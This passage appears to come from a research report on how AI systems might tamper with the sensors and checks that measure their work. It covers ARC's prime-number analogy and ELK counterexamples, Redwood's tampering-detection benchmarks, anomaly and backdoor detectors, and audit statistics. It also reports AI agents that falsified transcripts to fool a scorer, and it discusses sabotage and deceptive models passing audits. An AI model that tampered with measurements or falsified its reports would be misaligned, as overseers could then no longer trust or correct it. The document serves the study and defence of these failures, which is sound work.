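Christiano illustrates the danger with a test for prime numbers. The test divides aⁿ by n, where n is the number being tested and a is a random whole number smaller than n. If the remainder is a, n passes. For n = 7 and a = 2, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2, so 7 passes. For n = 15 and a = 2, 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8, so 15 fails and can't be prime.

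Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, whichever value of a the tester picks. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. Below one million there are 78,498 primes and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so if someone thoroughly tests random numbers in that range, only about 1 in 1,800 of those that pass will not be prime.

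The error rate can be much higher when someone searches for a passing number that also has some other property. If the property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the search may return mostly Carmichael numbers. An extreme case is a search for passing numbers that are larger than 17 and divisible by 17. No such number is prime, so every result is wrong, although the test is the same.

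In the analogy, a number that passes the test stands for a camera image of a smiling face, a prime for a happy person, and a Carmichael number for a tampered camera. An AI system that searches for actions leading to images of smiling faces could tamper with the camera. The system itself might not be able to tell a happy person from a tampered camera, which Christiano calls "an extremely weird situation".

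Better tests for primes exist. One uses the fact that if n is prime, the only numbers below n that leave a remainder of 1 when squared and divided by n are 1 and n − 1. The square of 67 is 4,489, which leaves 1 when divided by 561, so 561 is not prime. But mathematicians used the weaker test for a long time before finding the better ones in the 1970s. Christiano also knew of no case where two clearly different mechanisms were impossible to tell apart efficiently, though he thought this was only weak evidence that none exists. The analogy is therefore a good reason to distrust error rates measured on random examples, but a weaker reason to think that tampering could be undetectable.

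### Making tampering harder than the task

If nobody can recognise tampering by examining the AI system's internals, ARC's first alternative is to make tampering with the sensors harder than doing the job. Developers would install many redundant sensors, study how they can fail, and have people try to fool them. Secrets, unclonable objects and short deadlines could all make forgery harder.

Redundant sensors help because a real event can change several readings at once. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which a false reading changes only that reading, whereas a real change can also affect everything that depends on it. If the warehouse robot really moves a crate, both the camera image and the weight on the floor of each bay change. An agent that falsifies only the camera image leaves the weights unchanged. This advantage disappears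 if the agent controls the computer that collects all the readings.

ARC adds that defenders can use AI too, both to design sensors and to find their weaknesses. AI systems that might tamper would then be competing against all the other AI systems as well as people. Many of the most worrying plans involve building or recruiting another agent to do the tampering, and overseers can watch for that step.

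Defenders can also apply a conservative standard, rejecting any record that looks strange in a way that could have been avoided, without having to prove tampering. But when the check is a training reward, a stricter rule can weaken the incentive for honest work. In the delivery example, a rule that rejected a fifth of the honest attempts that now pass would lower the honest pass rate from 50% to 40%. If the trick still passed 40% of the time, training would no longer favour honest work. A stricter rule therefore helps only if it rejects a larger share of tricks than of honest attempts.

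ARC has two main worries about hardened sensors. The first is that an AI system may learn a different meaning of "sensor reading" from the one people have. If it learns that a reading is whatever ends up in a data centre's records, then taking over the data centre and rewriting the records produces perfect readings, however good the cameras are. The second is that the most capable AI systems might in effect aim to tamper, and only the balance of physical power would stop them. One mistaken assumption or outside shock could end that balance. The second worry seems harder to answer, because better sensors don't change what an AI system is trying to do.

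### When no sensor reveals the deception

Some tampering might get past every sensor. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK is "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting an AI system to reveal what it knows) describes a hypothetical system that secretly builds many tiny machines. They take apart the objects in a room and replace them with fakes that look the same from outside. If someone cracked a fake egg, the machines would make the right sound and quickly produce a yolk.

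In a more realistic version, the system searches for sensors and tampers with each one it finds. Hiding some sensors may not help, because the system could find them or guess their positions from the developers' past choices. New experiments can also fail if the system controls the equipment that performs or records them. And an AI system asked to design an experiment that reveals tampering might instead design one that carries out the tampering.

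Investigators can be misled if they judge a room more suspicious the fewer steps it takes to reveal that something is wrong. In an example from ARC, undoing 200 steps of tampering takes 10 steps, but undoing 1,100 takes 100. Creating fresh signs of tampering in an honest room takes no more than 100 steps, so the most thoroughly falsified room can look the safest.

These examples show that adding sensors can't guarantee safety against every possible AI system. They don't show that such deception is likely, and ARC claims only that these failures are possible. The tiny machines would work only if the overseers noticed nothing suspicious while the system built them, and no AI system in 2026 can build anything like them. Even such machines could not make a signal travel faster than light, so a timing check would still limit how far away the room could be, but it would not reveal whether the egg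 was real.

### Redwood's tampering datasets

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, ran early experiments on these ideas. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) created four text-only datasets with several measurements for each example.

In the diamond dataset, a short Python program puts a diamond in a vault, which is a list. A "robber" and a "protector" then change the list or the code around it. Three measurements check the shine, hardness and printed description of the contents. In one example, the robber takes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness is still in the vault, and altered code reports the right shine and description. All three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

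In the trusted part of each dataset, the measurements are always right. In the rest, some of the positive results are fake. A language model learns to predict the measurements. The researchers then try to turn it into a detector that separates real positives from fake ones, without giving it the true answers for the untrusted part.

| Question | Measurements | Score for predicting the measurements | Success at detecting fakes |
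|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault? | Shine, hardness, printed description | 0.93 | Four methods did much better than the simplest ones |
| Did the AI in a story reach its profit target? | The bank's website, a call to the bank, the transactions | 0.91 | The best method beat the simplest ones but was far from perfect |
| Does a text meet a certain condition? | Positive emotions, predictions and film references in an edited version | 0.75 | The best method did notably better than the simplest ones |
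| Is a computer program correct? | 5 to 10 test cases | 0.80 | No method did significantly better than the simplest ones |

The scores are AUROC values, meaning the chance that the model ranks a random example where all measurements are positive above a random example where at least one is not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The scores measure how well the model predicts the measurements, which a detector needs as a starting point. They do not measure how well it detects tampering.

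The simplest methods trained the model only on the trusted examples, or on all the examples as if every measurement were right. The method that did best on the stories used examples of failed tampering. If some measurements in an example are positive and others negative, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the language model's internal activity to tell these inconsistent examples from trusted ones. They then used it to look for examples where tampering had fully succeeded.

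Another probe looked for positive examples that seemed different from the trusted positive ones. A third method erased the information about whether all the measurements were positive, in the hope that a probe would then detect the truth. A fourth retrained the whole model but left out some of the untrusted examples when training it on the combined result.

For the diamond dataset, the paper states in one passage that the best methods did not come close to a detector trained on the true answers, but its summary table lists four that did. The diamond dataset is the least realistic of the four datasets. The one closest to a real job involves checking computer programs, and the new methods didn't help on it. Roger and colleagues were unsure whether this was due to the methods or the dataset, in which failed tampering leaves no strong evidence.

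The results are least informative about training, because the researchers created the fakes themselves and no AI system tried to evade the detectors. A detector can perform much worse once someone adapts to it, as Rahman and Tajdari found with their detector of hidden AI training.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models to answer correctly when one group of names appeared in the question and to follow a faulty rule when another group did. They then tested detectors that learned from easy questions with correct answers and had to flag uses of the faulty rule on hard ones. Detectors that also had access to the unlabelled test questions had reported average AUROC values of 0.78 to 0.94.

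No detector worked on every model and task. For Llama 3.1 8B, average scores on tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Tasks that were hard for one detector also tended to be hard for the others, so combining several would probably help less than hoped.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how its errors change. If the model handles a new input normally, its error on that input should rise and fall with its errors on trusted examples. In language models, the method detected several types of backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave) with an AUROC of at least 0.98. It worked even on models modified to fool detectors that read internal activity.

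That is a strong result, but a backdoor that researchers planted is much simpler than a plan to deceive several sensors at once. Evidence for other kinds of unusual behaviour is still preliminary.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has also released more realistic test data. Its *MALT* dataset (2025) contains 10,919 labelled records of AI agents at work, covering 21 models and 403 tasks in software and research. Developers can use these records to measure how accurately a monitor recognises bad behaviour. But *MALT* covers computer work, and the other datasets consist of text or ordinary images, so they don't show how well a detector would recognise a falsified reading from a robot's camera or scale.

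### Rewards, audits and evidence

The same check can be adequate for one purpose and dangerous for another.

| Use | How often the AI system can try | Whether it learns the result | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Thousands or millions of times | Yes, because each result changes its behaviour | Little each time, but repeated errors teach the wrong behaviour |
| Occasional audit | A few times | Only if someone tells it or trains it on the result | An investigation and perhaps a delay |
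| Evidence after an incident | Usually once | Too late to improve that attempt | Blame for the wrong system or person |

Physical checks are hardest to use in training. If a check wrongly passes 1 bad attempt in 10,000, 100,000 bad attempts produce about 10 false passes, and training makes the AI system more likely to repeat the behavior that produced them. Frequent use also weakens some checks. Each PUF test, for example, gives an agent that sees the messages more challenge-response pairs to learn from.

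A single false alarm has little effect on training, but repeated false alarms in the same conditions change the agent's behavior. If the check often rejects genuine deliveries on dark streets, the agent learns to avoid dark streets.

Developers who have a tampering detector must also decide whether to train against it. The main argument for doing so is that penalising the attempts it flags removes the reward for tampering. However, the agent could learn to tamper in ways the detector misses. The outcome depends on whether honest work is easier to learn than undetected tampering. Using the detector only for audits avoids this training pressure, though the agent may still get past it for other reasons.

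Audits can use slow and expensive methods, such as sending a person to look at the crate. Audits work best against frequent cheating. Suppose an auditor examines 2% of jobs and recognises 70% of the cheating in them. An agent that cheats on 100 jobs has a 76% chance of being caught at least once, but one that cheats only once has a 1.4% chance. If that one act could be catastrophic, the audit offers very little protection. Johnston and colleagues think that their detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better ones.

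Even 70% may be optimistic for subtle cheating. In *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, AI auditors and people with AI help checked nine machine-learning projects for sabotage. The best auditor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly better than the people, with an AUROC of 0.77 and a first suggested repair that was right 42% of the time.

An audit also becomes a kind of training if developers keep replacing the model until one passes. A deceptive version may eventually pass by luck.

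After an incident, investigators can spend weeks comparing different records. They also already know that something went wrong, so a failed check is more likely to indicate a fake. When fakes are rare, even a good check produces mostly false alarms. But if half of the records from the night of an incident are fake, and a check catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine records, about 95% of the records it flags will be fake. The remaining errors can be serious, since a company that blames the wrong AI system may leave the dangerous one running.

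The agent may also have had plenty of time to change the records. In cybersecurity tests that OpenAI ran in July 2026, AI agents tried to fool the automated scorer and falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Results therefore also need protection after they are measured.

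METR has since called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It would prefer that independent researchers carry out these investigations, or at least review them. If the incident involved a robot, those researchers would need the original sensor readings, stored where neither the agent nor the company that runs it could alter them.
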